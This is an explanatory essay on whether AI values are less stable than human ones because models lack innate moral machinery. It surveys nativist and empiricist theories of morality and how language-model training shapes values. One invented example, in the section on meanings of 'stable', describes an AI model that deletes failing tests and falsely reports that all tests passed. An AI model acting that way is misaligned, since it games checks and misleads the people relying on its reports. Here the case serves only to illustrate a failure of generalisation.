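# Are AI values less stable than human ones because AI lacks innate moral machinery?

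## What is the question, and what argument lies behind it?

A value is a lasting disposition to judge and act as though something matters. People have values such as honesty, loyalty and concern for others' pain. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, show outwardly similar dispositions. A model may refuse to help with a fraud, or admit a mistake the user missed. Calling such a disposition a value describes how the model judges and acts, and implies nothing about whether it feels anything.

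Many people suspect that a model's values are easier to dislodge than a person's. A common reason is that evolution built part of morality into humans, whereas a model got everything it has from training. Whether that is a good reason depends partly on an old dispute between moral nativism and moral empiricism. Nativists think some psychological structure specific to morality is innate. Empiricists think there is no such innate structure, and that people acquire morality through general learning, general emotions and culture. *Is Morality Innate?* (Prinz, 2007) lists evolutionary ethicists, developmental psychologists, social neuroscientists and even some cultural anthropologists among those who tend to think morality is inborn. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, leans the same way. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2025) that he feels strongly that human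 social desires, such as wanting to be in good standing with others, are "baked in", though he admitted he had no satisfying account of how a genome could specify so abstract a desire.

### The argument in three premises

Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Humans have innate moral machinery.
2. That machinery explains why human values are stable.
3. Language models lack it, and lack anything that does the same job.

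Therefore language models' values are less stable than human ones.

Innate moral machinery here means any unlearned structure that shapes moral development, whether principles, learning biases, emotions or rewards. This is broader than what nativists defend. An inborn pleasure in other people's approval would count, though an empiricist could accept it as a general emotion with no moral content. So premise 1 can be true even if moral nativism is false.

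The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes comes closest to stating the argument in full. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he proposes that the brain has an innate "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant when other people think well of us and unpleasant when they don't. Imagined onlookers have the same effect, so people take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching. Language models behave somewhat as if they had this reward too, which Byrnes attributes to their imitating humans. Pessimists reply that the imitation is fake, brittle or unstable and will break down as models grow more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI. The forum post *Niceness is unnatural* makes the related argument that kindness served a purpose for our ancestors that many other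 traits could have served, so another kind of mind need not develop kindness.

As evidence for premise 1, nativists look for moral ideas that children develop even if nobody teaches them, which is how Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, put the nativist claim. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, favour a stricter test borrowed from the study of language. They ask whether a learning mechanism with no built-in content, given only the experience that a child actually gets, could end up knowing what the child knows. If it couldn't, the child must have started with some innate content. If it could, the case for innate content is much weaker, though the child might still acquire the knowledge in some other way. Tooby and colleagues complain that psychologists treat general-purpose learning as the default and demand proof only from nativists.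 That complaint seems fair, but nativists need evidence for their view too.

A moral belief may be found everywhere because everyone learns it, so its universality is limited evidence that it is innate. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out in 1975 that everyone believes water quenches thirst, and everyone learned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) discusses this belief as a counterexample to defining innate traits as those that normally develop.

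Premise 2 claims both that human values are stable and that innate moral machinery makes them so. Evidence that people with weaker or damaged machinery have less stable values would support the premise. The premise would be weaker if something else explained the stability equally well, such as decades spent among the same friends, laws and institutions, or a better way of learning. Sutskever raised this last possibility with Patel. People learn reliably even in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and he took this as a sign that humans "might just have better machine learning, period". If he is right, human values might carry over to new situations better than a model's do, even without innate moral machinery. Premise 2 would then be false even though the argument's conclusion was true.

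Byrnes's own account also raises a problem for premise 2. He argues that Approval Reward creates no particular pressure to keep one's present values. If the people you admire would be impressed by a change of heart, the reward favours the change. An innate drive could therefore stay the same for a lifetime while the values it supports changed with the person's social circle, so evidence for innate machinery doesn't settle whether values are stable.

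Nobody disputes the part of premise 3 that says models have no genome or hypothalamus. It is harder to establish that they also lack "anything that does the same job". Large swings in a model's values after a change of wording, or after a little unrelated training, would support that claim. Evidence against it would be a structure that forms early in training, hardly changes during later training, and steers what the model goes on to learn.

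The conclusion also compares AI with humans, which requires measuring both in the same way. A model contradicting itself on a moral question is little evidence that its values are less stable than human ones until someone has asked people a similar question in a similar way.

### What "innate" can mean

The word "innate" has caused trouble for more than a century. In 1991 the biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings: present at birth, caused by a genetic difference, adapted over evolution, unchanging throughout development, shared by the whole species, and not learned. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later reviewed the scientific and philosophical literature and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found twenty-six candidate definitions, eight of which they thought worth keeping. Arguments about morality mostly rely on three senses of the word.

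In one sense, a trait is innate if the organism did not learn it. This is the plainest meaning in psychology, and the one meant by "unlearned structure" above.

In another sense, a trait is innate if it develops reliably across a range of environments. *Innateness and Canalization*, by the philosopher André Ariew, connects this sense to the biologist C. H. Waddington's idea of canalization, in which development is channeled toward the same end despite differences in surroundings. Ariew denies that high heritability amounts to innateness. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences, so it can't be measured for a trait that doesn't vary, such as having one head.

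Moral foundations theory, a leading nativist account, uses a looser sense of "innate". In *Moral Foundations Theory*, the psychologists Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) take the word to mean "organized in advance of experience" and reject the idea that it means hardwired. They borrow an image from the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which nature writes the first draft of a book and experience revises it, heavily in childhood and somewhat less in adulthood.

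Graham and colleagues retell an experiment that shows how a trait can be innate in one sense and not in another. Susan Mineka and Michael Cook took young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes and showed them a video of an adult monkey reacting with terror to a toy snake. After a single viewing, the young monkeys were afraid of the toy. Other young monkeys watched an adult react with the same terror to plastic flowers, but did not learn to fear them. The fear of snakes is learned, so it is not innate in the "unlearned" sense. But the monkeys were ready to learn that fear, and not a fear of flowers, before they saw the video, so their minds were organised in advance of experience. Whether the fear develops reliably depends on which environments one includes. It will probably appear wherever the adults are afraid of snakes, but these young monkeys didn't have it before the video.

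Even the distinction between learned and unlearned behaviour is unclear. Mallard ducklings recognise the adult mallard call soon after hatching, apparently by instinct. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, describe studies in which ducklings recognised it better if they had heard their own calls while still in the egg. Those calls sound quite unlike the adult one, so hearing them isn't a lesson in the adult call, but it is also more than background support like warmth or oxygen.

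This matters for premise 2 because people easily assume that what is innate is fixed. In questionnaire studies about birdsong, people called a song innate when told either that it was insensitive to the environment or that all members of the species sang it. Scientists answered much as laypeople did, although the samples of scientists were small. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* (2012), calls the step from "it is an adaptation" to "it is innate" to "it does not depend on learning" highly unreliable. One of the eight definitions on Mameli and Bateson's shortlist is insensitivity to certain environmental changes *after* development. If "innate" means that, premise 2 is true by definition and explains nothing. It is safer to use "innate" to mean unlearned and to treat whether the resulting values last as a separate factual question.

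### What "stable" can mean

"Stable" can refer to four different properties. Values are stable across contexts if the same ones appear whatever the topic, wording, role or social setting. They are stable over time if a person still holds them months or years later. They are stable under further training if they survive later learning that was not meant to change them. They generalise if they guide behaviour as intended in situations unlike those in which the person or model learned them.

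An invented case shows how much these can differ. Suppose a shop trains an assistant to be honest with customers, using thousands of conversations about orders, refunds and faulty goods. Testers then ask it about a known defect in a kettle 1,000 times, politely and rudely, in English and in Spanish, sometimes posing as the shop's manager. The assistant admits the defect 980 times, so its honesty is highly stable across these contexts.

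Next, the shop trains the assistant for another day on advertising copy to liven up its prose, without intending to change its honesty. When the testers repeat their questions, it now admits the defect only 600 times. The assistant's honesty held up well across contexts but not under further training, and the testers could not have discovered this by rewording their questions in the first round.

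Suppose the assistant, as it was before the advertising copy, is given a new job repairing the shop's software without supervision. It deletes two tests that its code keeps failing and reports that every test has passed. This is a failure of generalisation. Perhaps its training taught it to be honest about kettles but not about its own work. Or perhaps it learned only to admit a fault when a customer asks, which is a narrower habit than honesty. The 980 good answers are consistent with both explanations. Sutskever suggested to Patel that much of the difficulty of giving AI human values may result from unreliable generalisation of this kind.

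Stability over time differs from the other kinds of stability. If the shop keeps a copy of the original assistant and runs it in five years, it will behave as it does today, apart from the randomness in how models pick their words. Holding the same values for five years is much harder for a person, who keeps learning throughout.

So "human values are more stable" might be true of one property and false of another, and innate machinery might matter more for some properties than for others. A reward that operates throughout life could pull a person back after a bad influence, which is most like stability under further training. A learning bias, like the monkeys' readiness to fear snakes, seems more likely to affect generalisation, since it determines which lesson the learner draws from an ambiguous experience.

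### How a language model comes to have values

A language model is a very large network of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. Much of that writing is people arguing, apologising, praising and blaming, so a model has to learn a good deal about what humans value to predict it well. After pretraining, the model can continue a letter from a good person as easily as one from a swindler. Many developers then add midtraining, in which they train the model on further documents they have chosen, which may include descriptions of how an AI should behave.

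Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, an automatic check or another model trained to predict human ratings. Post-training produces a default persona, the character the model presents to users, with fairly consistent habits of honesty, caution and helpfulness.

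After that the weights usually stay fixed. If a user argues with the model, the argument will affect its answers in that conversation, because the model responds to everything said so far. But the weights do not change, and a new conversation starts from the same ones. Lasting change comes when the developer, or anyone else with access to the weights, trains the model again.

In his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system that starts out random and a "Steering Subsystem" that the genes specify, which contains the social drives. In his account, people also learn much of what they value, but an innate reward keeps shaping those values throughout life. A model's reward stops when training stops. If someone retrains the model toward different ends, it has nothing like Approval Reward to pull it back unless the new trainers supply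 it. This is probably the strongest case for premise 3.

Pretraining is the obvious candidate for an AI counterpart to innate moral machinery, since it gives later training a draft to revise. *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, examined how models balance being informative against making the listener feel good. It found that this balance shifted most early in training, and that the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback data or training method. Later training therefore seems to overwrite the draft only partly. Yet the balance also shifted predictably when a prompt told the model to put the listener's feelings first. People also change their tone on request, however, and tact is only a small part of morality.

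## What moral machinery do nativists say is innate?

Nativists agree that something about morality is innate, but they disagree about how much. Some think children start life with moral principles, while others think they start with little more than a talent for absorbing the values around them. Four proposals cover most of this range, and those with less innate content leave a larger role for culture.

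### Universal moral grammar

The philosopher Susan Dwyer, the legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser propose the most innate content. They think all humans share a universal moral grammar, a set of unconscious principles for judging actions. They base this on the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with principles of grammar. The philosopher John Rawls had already compared morality to grammar in 1971, when he suggested that our sense of justice might be as hard to put into rules as our sense of what is grammatical.

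Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, illustrate this kind of knowledge with an example from English. People say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Few speakers can explain why, and nobody teaches children the rule, yet young children don't break it. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition conclude that children already have a principle that excludes the second sentence. Hauser and his co-authors suspect that moral judgment works similarly.

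Nativists draw much of their evidence from trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people who can't get off the track. In the switch case, a passenger can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, someone on a bridge can save the five only by shoving a large man into the trolley's path. Either act kills one person and saves five, yet most people think it is permissible to turn the trolley but not to shove the man. The rule "never kill" would forbid both acts and "save as many lives as possible" would permit both, so neither explains the pattern.

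Mikhail's 2007 article *Universal moral grammar* proposes that people are intuitive lawyers who unconsciously work out a description of what an agent did before they judge it. They begin by putting the events in order. When Denise turns a trolley away from five people, the five are safe before the person on the side track dies, whereas Frank has to shove a man into a trolley's path before the five are safe.

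Next they work out what causes what. The collision with the large man saves the five because his body stops the trolley, but nothing that happens to the person on the side track helps anyone.

Then they infer the agent's intentions. Unless told otherwise, people assume that Denise and Frank both want to save the five. They treat anything the agent must bring about to reach that goal as an intended means, and any other result as a side effect. Frank's plan requires the man to be hit, so hitting him is a means, whereas Denise's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, so hitting the man there is a side effect.

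Finally, they apply two legal rules to this description. One is a ban on intentional battery, which roughly means deliberately making harmful contact with people who haven't consented. People infer without being told that the man on the bridge would object. The other is the principle of double effect, which permits a harmful act if the harm is only a foreseen side effect, the good outweighs it, and no better option is available. Frank commits intentional battery. Denise also causes harmful contact, but only as a side effect, so the principle permits her act.

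An early experiment with 40 participants, which Mikhail (2023) presents alongside this analysis, found a sharp split between the two cases. In a much larger online experiment that followed, *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) collected answers from about 5,000 people. They compared only the first dilemma each person saw, so that answering one case could not influence the answer to another. Of the people who read about Denise, 89% thought it was morally permissible for her to turn the trolley, but only 11% of those who read about Frank thought it was permissible for him to shove the man.

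Frank's act also differs from Denise's in that he touches his victim and creates a new threat, whereas she redirects an existing one. The researchers wrote two further cases to isolate the difference between means and side effects. In both, a bystander only throws a switch. Ned can send the trolley onto a side track where a heavy man's body will slow it down, giving the five time to escape. Oscar can send it onto a side track where a heavy object will slow it down, but a man is standing in front of the object. The man dies before the five are safe in both cases, so the order of events is the same, but Ned needs the man to be there and Oscar doesn't. Ned's act seemed permissible to 56% of people and Oscar's to 72%.

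That result supports Mikhail's analysis, but not strongly. The gap was 78 percentage points between Denise and Frank but 16 between Ned and Oscar, which suggests that much of the reaction to Frank comes from something other than the distinction between means and side effects. More than half of participants also approved of Ned's act, even though the principle of double effect should rule it out.

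Hauser and colleagues divided people by age, sex, religion, education, ethnicity and nationality to look for a group that did not distinguish Denise from Frank. The difference between the two cases was statistically significant in every group large enough to test except the 16 people from Ireland, where it fell just short. Although the visitors came from 120 countries, all of them answered in English and most came from English-speaking countries, so the study can't show that the principles are universal.

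Participants were much worse at explaining their verdicts than at reaching them. Hauser and colleagues asked people who had judged a pair of cases differently to say why, and accepted any real difference between the cases as a sufficient explanation. Only 30% gave one for Denise and Frank, and 13% for Ned and Oscar. A participant quoted by Mikhail wrote, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario." *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) found that people could explain some principles better than others. Participants generally cited the ideas that acting is worse than failing to act and that physical contact makes harm worse, but not the distinction between means and side effects.

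### The poverty of the moral stimulus

None of this yet shows that the principles are innate. For that, Mikhail relies on an argument that Chomsky made famous in linguistics. Applied to morality, it runs:

1. Adults, and even young children, make moral distinctions that require abstract knowledge of such things as intention, consent, means and side effects.
2. Nobody teaches children this knowledge explicitly. Most adults couldn't, because they can't state it themselves.
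3. Children don't get it through imitation, socialisation or any other known kind of learning from the people around them.
4. If children know more than their experience could have taught them, they must have started with some of that knowledge.

Therefore some moral knowledge is innate.

The argument depends partly on how much children know. The philosopher Chandra Sripada objected that they mostly learn simple commands such as "share your toys", which parents repeat endlessly. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, Mikhail replies that Sripada badly underestimates what children know. He thinks even young children's moral knowledge resembles a developed legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and responsibility for accidents. But he concludes only that this knowledge "may be innate", which is more cautious than the argument's conclusion. In *Universal moral grammar* he likewise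 claims only "at least modest support" for an innate moral faculty.

Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. People who can't state a principle weren't taught it in words, but they might still have picked it up from examples. Hauser and colleagues illustrate unconscious knowledge with a baseball player who runs to the right spot to catch a fly ball but can't explain how. Players get better at this through practice, and their knowledge of baseball isn't innate. Hauser and colleagues leave open whether a child's surroundings provide enough information to construct a moral grammar. Prinz finds the evidence for an innate morality unpersuasive and thinks general learning and emotion are enough to explain morality.

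Hauser and colleagues suggest that the principles of universal moral grammar come with "parameters" that each culture sets in its own way. Every society restricts killing, for example, but societies disagree about who may kill whom and when. In some, a wife's adultery obliged her own relatives to kill her, while in the old American South that duty fell to her husband. On this view, a child works out which of a limited range of moralities its society has, rather than learning one from scratch.

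In *Moral Nativism*, Rex and Abrantes (2016) doubt this part of the theory, finding little evidence that moral judgments follow the model of principles and parameters. Everyone accepts that morality varies across cultures, but the model also requires the variation to come in a limited set of options. Hauser and colleagues leave the existence of moral parameters as an open research question and say that their analogy doesn't depend on this particular model of language. Replying to critics including Prinz, Hauser and two co-authors (2011) go further, saying the research will be interesting "irrespective of the strength of the analogy". If Rex and Abrantes are right, the theory would lose its account of how cultures differ, but people might still share some unconscious principles.

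Rex and Abrantes accept part of nativism. They think children learn moral rules so easily that the human brain must be prepared for them in some way. This is a weaker claim than Mikhail's, since a brain can be prepared to learn a rule without containing it.

### Moral foundations theory

Moral foundations theory is the best-known account of what such preparation might involve. Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and their colleagues think evolution prepared people to care about several kinds of moral concern, each of which helped our ancestors with a recurring problem. Graham and colleagues list five:

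| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Some things that trigger it now |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting vulnerable children | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters |
| Fairness | Getting the benefits of cooperation without being cheated | Marital infidelity, broken vending machines |
| Loyalty | Holding a coalition together | Sports teams, nations |
| Authority | Getting along within a hierarchy | Bosses, respected professionals |
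| Sanctity | Avoiding disease | Unfamiliar sexual practices, immigration |

On this account, people are born with a readiness to feel and judge quickly about certain subjects, not with a rule such as the principle of double effect. Things outside the problem this readiness evolved for can also trigger it. For example, people feel cheated when a vending machine keeps their money, although a machine can't cheat anyone and our ancestors never encountered one.

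On this theory, children should find it easier to learn that hurting a playmate is wrong than to learn an arbitrary rule of the same complexity, just as the monkeys were readier to fear snakes than flowers. People with the same foundations can still end up with quite different values, because culture determines how much each foundation develops and what triggers it. One society may turn the authority foundation into elaborate rules of deference, while another teaches children to question their elders. In surveys of Americans, Haidt and Graham found that liberals gave most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weighted all five foundations more evenly.

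Graham and colleagues don't regard the list as final, and have considered adding liberty. This makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who finds a widespread moral concern that doesn't fit can propose another foundation. The claim about ease of learning is easier to test, but an empiricist can explain some of it without any special preparation for morality. A child who has been hit knows that it hurts, so the rule against hitting makes immediate sense, while no similar experience supports a rule about which hand to eat with.

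### An innate system for acquiring norms

Sripada, whose objection Mikhail answered, also thinks some moral machinery is innate. He and the philosopher Stephen Stich think people have an innate system for acquiring norms, whatever those norms are. Their chapter *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, first published in 2006) defines a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do that holds independently of any law or institution. People follow norms partly as ends in themselves, and get angry at those who break them.

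Their argument starts from the anthropological record. Every known society, including isolated groups of hunter-gatherers, has norms, and norms about killing, assault, incest, sharing and helping recur across societies. But the rules under each theme differ enormously. The Semai of the Malaysian rain forest may not hit or even insult one another, while the Yanomamö of South America often settle conflicts by violence and admire displays of fighting spirit. Even the ban on incest within the immediate family has exceptions, since brothers and sisters married openly in Roman Egypt.

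Children learn the norms of their community rather than those of their ancestry. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, report that all normal children seem to know some norms by age three to five, and that by nine they show much of the moral diversity found among adults of different cultures. Something universal therefore seems to produce very different results in different places, as one would expect if the innate part of morality were a way of learning norms.

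Sripada and Stich divide the system into two mechanisms. The acquisition mechanism detects signs of a norm, such as people getting angry at someone's behaviour, and infers the rule. The execution mechanism then stores the rule, creates a desire to follow it, detects violations, and creates a desire to punish them. A child who sees adults scold someone for eating before the elders might infer the rule, start waiting for the elders, and soon scold younger children who don't wait.

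People want to comply with norms whether or not they believe that doing so will benefit them. This distinguishes norms from the many rules people follow out of prudence, such as keeping receipts for the tax office. People also don't choose which norms to acquire. Kelly and Stich say that nobody can decide to turn the acquisition mechanism on or off, though it may gradually turn off from late adolescence.

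Sripada and Stich's model leaves nearly all the content of morality to culture. The system can store rules about violence, sex, food or burial. It is specific to norms, many of which English speakers would not call moral, so it isn't obviously specific to morality, as moral nativism requires it to be. Sripada and Stich leave open whether innate biases favour some norms over others, so one could combine their model with moral foundations theory. The mechanism would then learn any norm, but some more readily than others.

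A long line of research suggests that children treat moral rules as special. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and others asked children whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it. From about three and a half, children tended to say that harming someone would still be wrong, but that breaking a convention, such as not talking in class until called on, would be all right. Kelly and Stich argue that growing evidence contradicts the neat division between moral rules and conventions that Turiel's followers drew from these experiments. If Turiel's followers are right, the innate system probably needs more structure than Sripada and Stich gave it.

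The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) challenges the view that the mental processes behind norms are specialised for norms and genetically inherited. The facts about children and cultures don't refute her, since a general ability to learn from other people might also produce norms in every culture, and different ones in each. Motivation is probably the strongest reason to posit a special mechanism. A general learner could easily discover that people punish those who eat before the elders, but this wouldn't explain why a child comes to *want* to wait even when nobody is watching.

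### Innate affective learning

The philosopher Peter Carruthers tries to explain this desire in *Innateness in Mind*. He accepts that people probably have an innate psychology for norms, but adds a more general mechanism that changes feelings to match beliefs about value. If you come to believe that something is good, you start to feel differently about it.

His starting point is the placebo effect. People who expect a pill to relieve their pain often feel less pain, and their brains' reward and punishment networks change along with what they report. Expectations also make wine taste better to people who think it is expensive, and clean air smell unpleasant to people who expect body odour. In the experiment closest to moral learning, telling children that "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad" gave them matching attitudes toward the two invented groups, but pairing the groups with pleasant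 and unpleasant things did not.

Carruthers also cites a well-replicated finding that people who have to choose between two things they like equally tend afterwards to prefer the one they chose. This happens even in infants in their second year, people with severe amnesia who can't remember choosing, and people who chose blindly. Carruthers suggests that people observe their own choice, infer that the chosen thing must be better, and then come to like it more. The same inference would let a child learn values by watching what other people choose. He admits that nobody has yet tested this explanation.

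The mechanism instils norms in stages. A girl hears that wasting food is bad, or sees adults act as though it is, and believes it. The belief makes her feel bad about leaving food on her plate. Her parents' approval and disapproval then strengthen the feeling, much as Byrnes's proposed Approval Reward would. Carruthers thinks evolution favoured this arrangement because our ancestors lived in small groups that expected members to share their values. Someone who only pretended would have had to be constantly on guard, and others would probably have noticed.

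Carruthers is unsure whether to count the mechanism as nativist or empiricist, because it works on tastes, pains and prices as well as morals. It is innate moral machinery in the broad sense, but an empiricist could accept it without changing their view much. The evidence is stronger for the general effect than for its role in morality, because most of the experiments concern pain, taste and simple preferences rather than convictions that people would make sacrifices for.

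### What each proposal predicts about stability

Of the four proposals, universal moral grammar predicts the most fixed content and gives the most direct support to the premise that innate machinery makes human values stable. If the principles are innate and culture can't rewrite them, people should go on distinguishing Frank from Denise wherever they live and whatever they come to believe. But the principles cover only part of what people value. Someone's verdicts on trolleys could stay the same for life while their honesty changed, and Hauser and colleagues stress that they studied judgment, not behaviour. Culture would also set the parameters, so two people with identical principles could have different settings.

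People might be able to override even innate principles. Carruthers points out that people can learn to enjoy bitter tastes despite an innate dislike of them. Hauser and colleagues suggest that morality may differ from language. Linguists who discover a rule of grammar go on speaking as before, but people who discover their own moral principles may start to reason with them.

Moral foundations theory implies that the broad concerns should be more stable than the values people build on them. A person might move from a strict religious community to a liberal city and come to care less about purity and more about fairness, without losing the capacity to feel either concern. The theory also implies that some values will be harder to instil than others. Values that are easy to learn may also be easy to unlearn, so the claim that they last longer would need separate evidence.

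If people are born with a mechanism for learning norms, their values should vary with their community. A Semai child raised among the Yanomamö should acquire Yanomamö norms about violence and feel their force as strongly as any other Yanomamö. A whole society's norms can also change. Sripada and Stich mention the gradual change in Western norms about harm over the past 400 years, during which the innate mechanism presumably stayed the same. On their account, a norm persists partly because other people punish those who break it, and it loses this support if those people stop accepting the norm.

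The stability of an adult's values depends largely on whether the acquisition mechanism turns itself off, which Kelly and Stich mention only as a possibility. If it does, a woman who emigrates at 40 should keep the norms of her childhood and follow local ones mainly out of prudence. Otherwise, she should gradually come to feel the new norms as her own. The same innate machinery could therefore make adult values very stable or only as stable as their surroundings.

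If Carruthers is right about the mechanism, people should acquire values quickly and often keep them for a long time. In one experiment, making a choice changed people's preferences, and the change was still detectable three years later. In another, people read one short story about a fictional group, and the attitudes they formed survived many rounds of training designed to reverse them. But a mechanism that turns beliefs about value into feelings should also respond when those beliefs change, so a persuasive new community might instil its own values just as quickly.

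The old values might persist, however. Carruthers argues that when animals stop responding to something that no longer brings a reward, they still value it but have learned that it isn't valuable here or now. The original response can return at once when the reward does. If moral values behave similarly, a person who adopts a new community's values may still have the old ones, which may return on a visit home without any relearning.

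## How could people learn morality without innate moral machinery?

Empiricists have to explain how children who start with no moral principles come to hold values they feel strongly about, and why this happens in every society. They accept that children start with much else, including emotions, a liking for company and a talent for learning from other people.

### Morality as a by-product

Prinz illustrates the idea with two animal tricks. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to play toy pianos, although pigeons have no instinct for music. In a flea circus, the fleas seem to play catch because the trainer has coated the ball with a chemical they dislike, so each flea knocks it away toward another. Prinz thinks morality draws on both general-purpose learning, as the pigeons do, and instincts that evolved for something else, as the fleas do.

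On his definition, a woman has a moral attitude to stealing if she would feel guilt or shame at stealing and would blame others who steal. So he has to explain how people come to feel ordinary emotions about an action, both when they do it themselves and when others do it.

Moral learning begins with caregivers. Suppose a boy keeps grabbing his sister's food, and each time his father shouts at him or turns cold. The boy feels frightened or sad, and after a while he feels bad at the thought of grabbing, which Prinz takes to be the beginning of guilt. He also imitates the way adults reason about such acts. Because people are good at taking another's perspective, he can imagine being a stranger whose food someone has taken, and get angry on the stranger's behalf. Monkeys, by contrast, punish thieves who steal from them but may ignore a theft from another monkey. People also have emotions about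 emotions. The father gets angrier if the boy isn't sorry, so the boy also learns what he is supposed to feel.

Prinz thinks every society trains its children like this because it needs to. People are clever enough to see when they could gain from theft or violence, and a group whose members felt no reluctance about either would fall apart.

He admits the account is speculative. Some of his evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at a neutral word such as "often". These people judged characters in stories more harshly when the story contained the word, and even condemned some whom other participants had described favourably. The experiment shows that an emotion can change a moral verdict, but not that moral verdicts consist of emotions.

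### Replies to the nativists

Nativists often start from moral rules that seem to exist everywhere. Prinz points out that most cultures also have fire, clothing and marriage, because people everywhere face similar problems with similar minds. He thinks a nativist must show that a rule really is universal, that nothing else explains it equally well, and that the innate part of the explanation is specific to morality.

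A rule against harm is the obvious candidate for an innate moral rule, but societies also permit wars, beatings and painful initiations. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had beheaded someone. Prinz concludes that the universal rule amounts to "don't harm people unless there is a reason to", which he considers empty. Yet the rule does seem to have some content, since people expect a reason for hitting someone but not for whistling. Still, the need to live together could explain this shared presumption against harm without any innate rule.

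How people share also varies between societies. Anthropologists had people in fifteen small-scale societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Western players offer about 45% on average, while the Machiguenga of Peru offered 26%, and their most common offer was 15%. The Machiguenga live by foraging and small family farms, and rarely depend on people outside the family. Offers were more equal in societies that rely on trade or on hunting large animals together. Prinz takes this to suggest that people learn fairness from the way they make a living. A nativist could reply that even the Machiguenga offered far more than a token amount.

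Prinz's best example is incest. He accepts that people may have an innate tendency to avoid sex with close relatives, but he distinguishes avoiding something from condemning it. People avoid rotten food without thinking that anyone who eats it has done wrong. If avoidance comes naturally, a society may not need a rule, and in one large survey only 44% of cultures had a taboo on incest within the immediate family. A culture without an explicit taboo might still condemn incest when it happened, so the figure doesn't settle whether condemning incest is innate. Still, the distinction is useful, because much evidence for innate social behaviour is not by itself evidence for innate morality.

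Dwyer applies the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument to the distinction between moral rules and conventions, which children begin to draw between the ages of two and three although nobody explains it to them. Prinz replies that parents demonstrate the distinction. They tend to respond to moral offences with force and talk of rights, and to breaches of convention with reasoning and talk of social order. Researchers have observed this in parents of three-year-olds, but children begin to draw the distinction before that age, so Prinz has to assume that parents of younger children do the same. He adds that at a party he attended, the parents of four 18-month-olds got angry when the children hurt each other but not when they had bad manners.

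Children also condemn things that nobody has punished them for, such as murder. Prinz thinks this is easy to explain, because adults tell children not to hurt people and children can apply that rule to new cases. He predicts that children will be bad at guessing adults' views where there is no such general rule, as with much of sexual morality. He challenges nativists to name a moral inference that children make without having had enough instruction to learn it. The distinction between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect looks like a good candidate.

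### What Hauser, Young and Cushman answer

Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, respond to a commentary in which Prinz argued that emotions constitute moral judgments. They agree with him on much. In their view, the concepts of action, intention, cause and consequence belong to general cognition, and the moral faculty consists only of the principles that combine these concepts into a verdict.

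Hauser and colleagues then ask how people get from an event to the right emotion. Before people can feel angry at Frank for shoving a man off a footbridge, something in their minds has to classify the shove as the kind of act that deserves anger. Prinz says the word "wrong" expresses a sentiment, which is a standing disposition to feel various emotions. Hauser and colleagues reply that a disposition that sorts acts and produces emotions is just what they call the moral faculty.

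This is a good objection to the idea that raw feeling could replace principles, but it doesn't show that the principles are innate. The boy who learned not to grab food also has a disposition that sorts acts and produces guilt, and he learned it from his father. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether principles like the one about means and side effects are specific to morality. If those principles are general, they should also influence judgments that have nothing to do with right and wrong, and the researchers recommend looking for such cases.

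They also mention a comparison with language learning that nobody had made systematically when they wrote. Children learn a first language quickly and without lessons, while adults learn a second one slowly and with effort. If morality resembles language, an adult who moves to a society with different values should find them similarly hard to acquire. Prinz doubts that adults would find this so hard. We could learn a lot from the answer about how fixed adult values are.

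### Moral thinking as an inherited skill

An empiricist still has to explain why children come to want to follow norms when nobody is watching. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, thinks ordinary reward learning can explain this. Her example is a Victorian child who stands up whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child does it for smiles and attention. Because the feeling of standing up so often comes just before these rewards, it becomes pleasant in itself, and the child keeps standing up for adults without expecting anything in return. Psychologists have found the same kind of learning in many other animals.

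Heyes explains much early punishment of rule-breakers even more simply. People and animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises, so a child may be unfriendly to anyone who behaves unusually. In one set of experiments, three-year-olds watched an adult use an object in a certain way and then protested when a puppet used it differently. Nativists think the children were enforcing a norm. Heyes suggests two ways to test her explanation. If she is right, the protests should fade when the puppet's action is made equally familiar, and reverse when children are rewarded beforehand for doing the opposite of what adults do.

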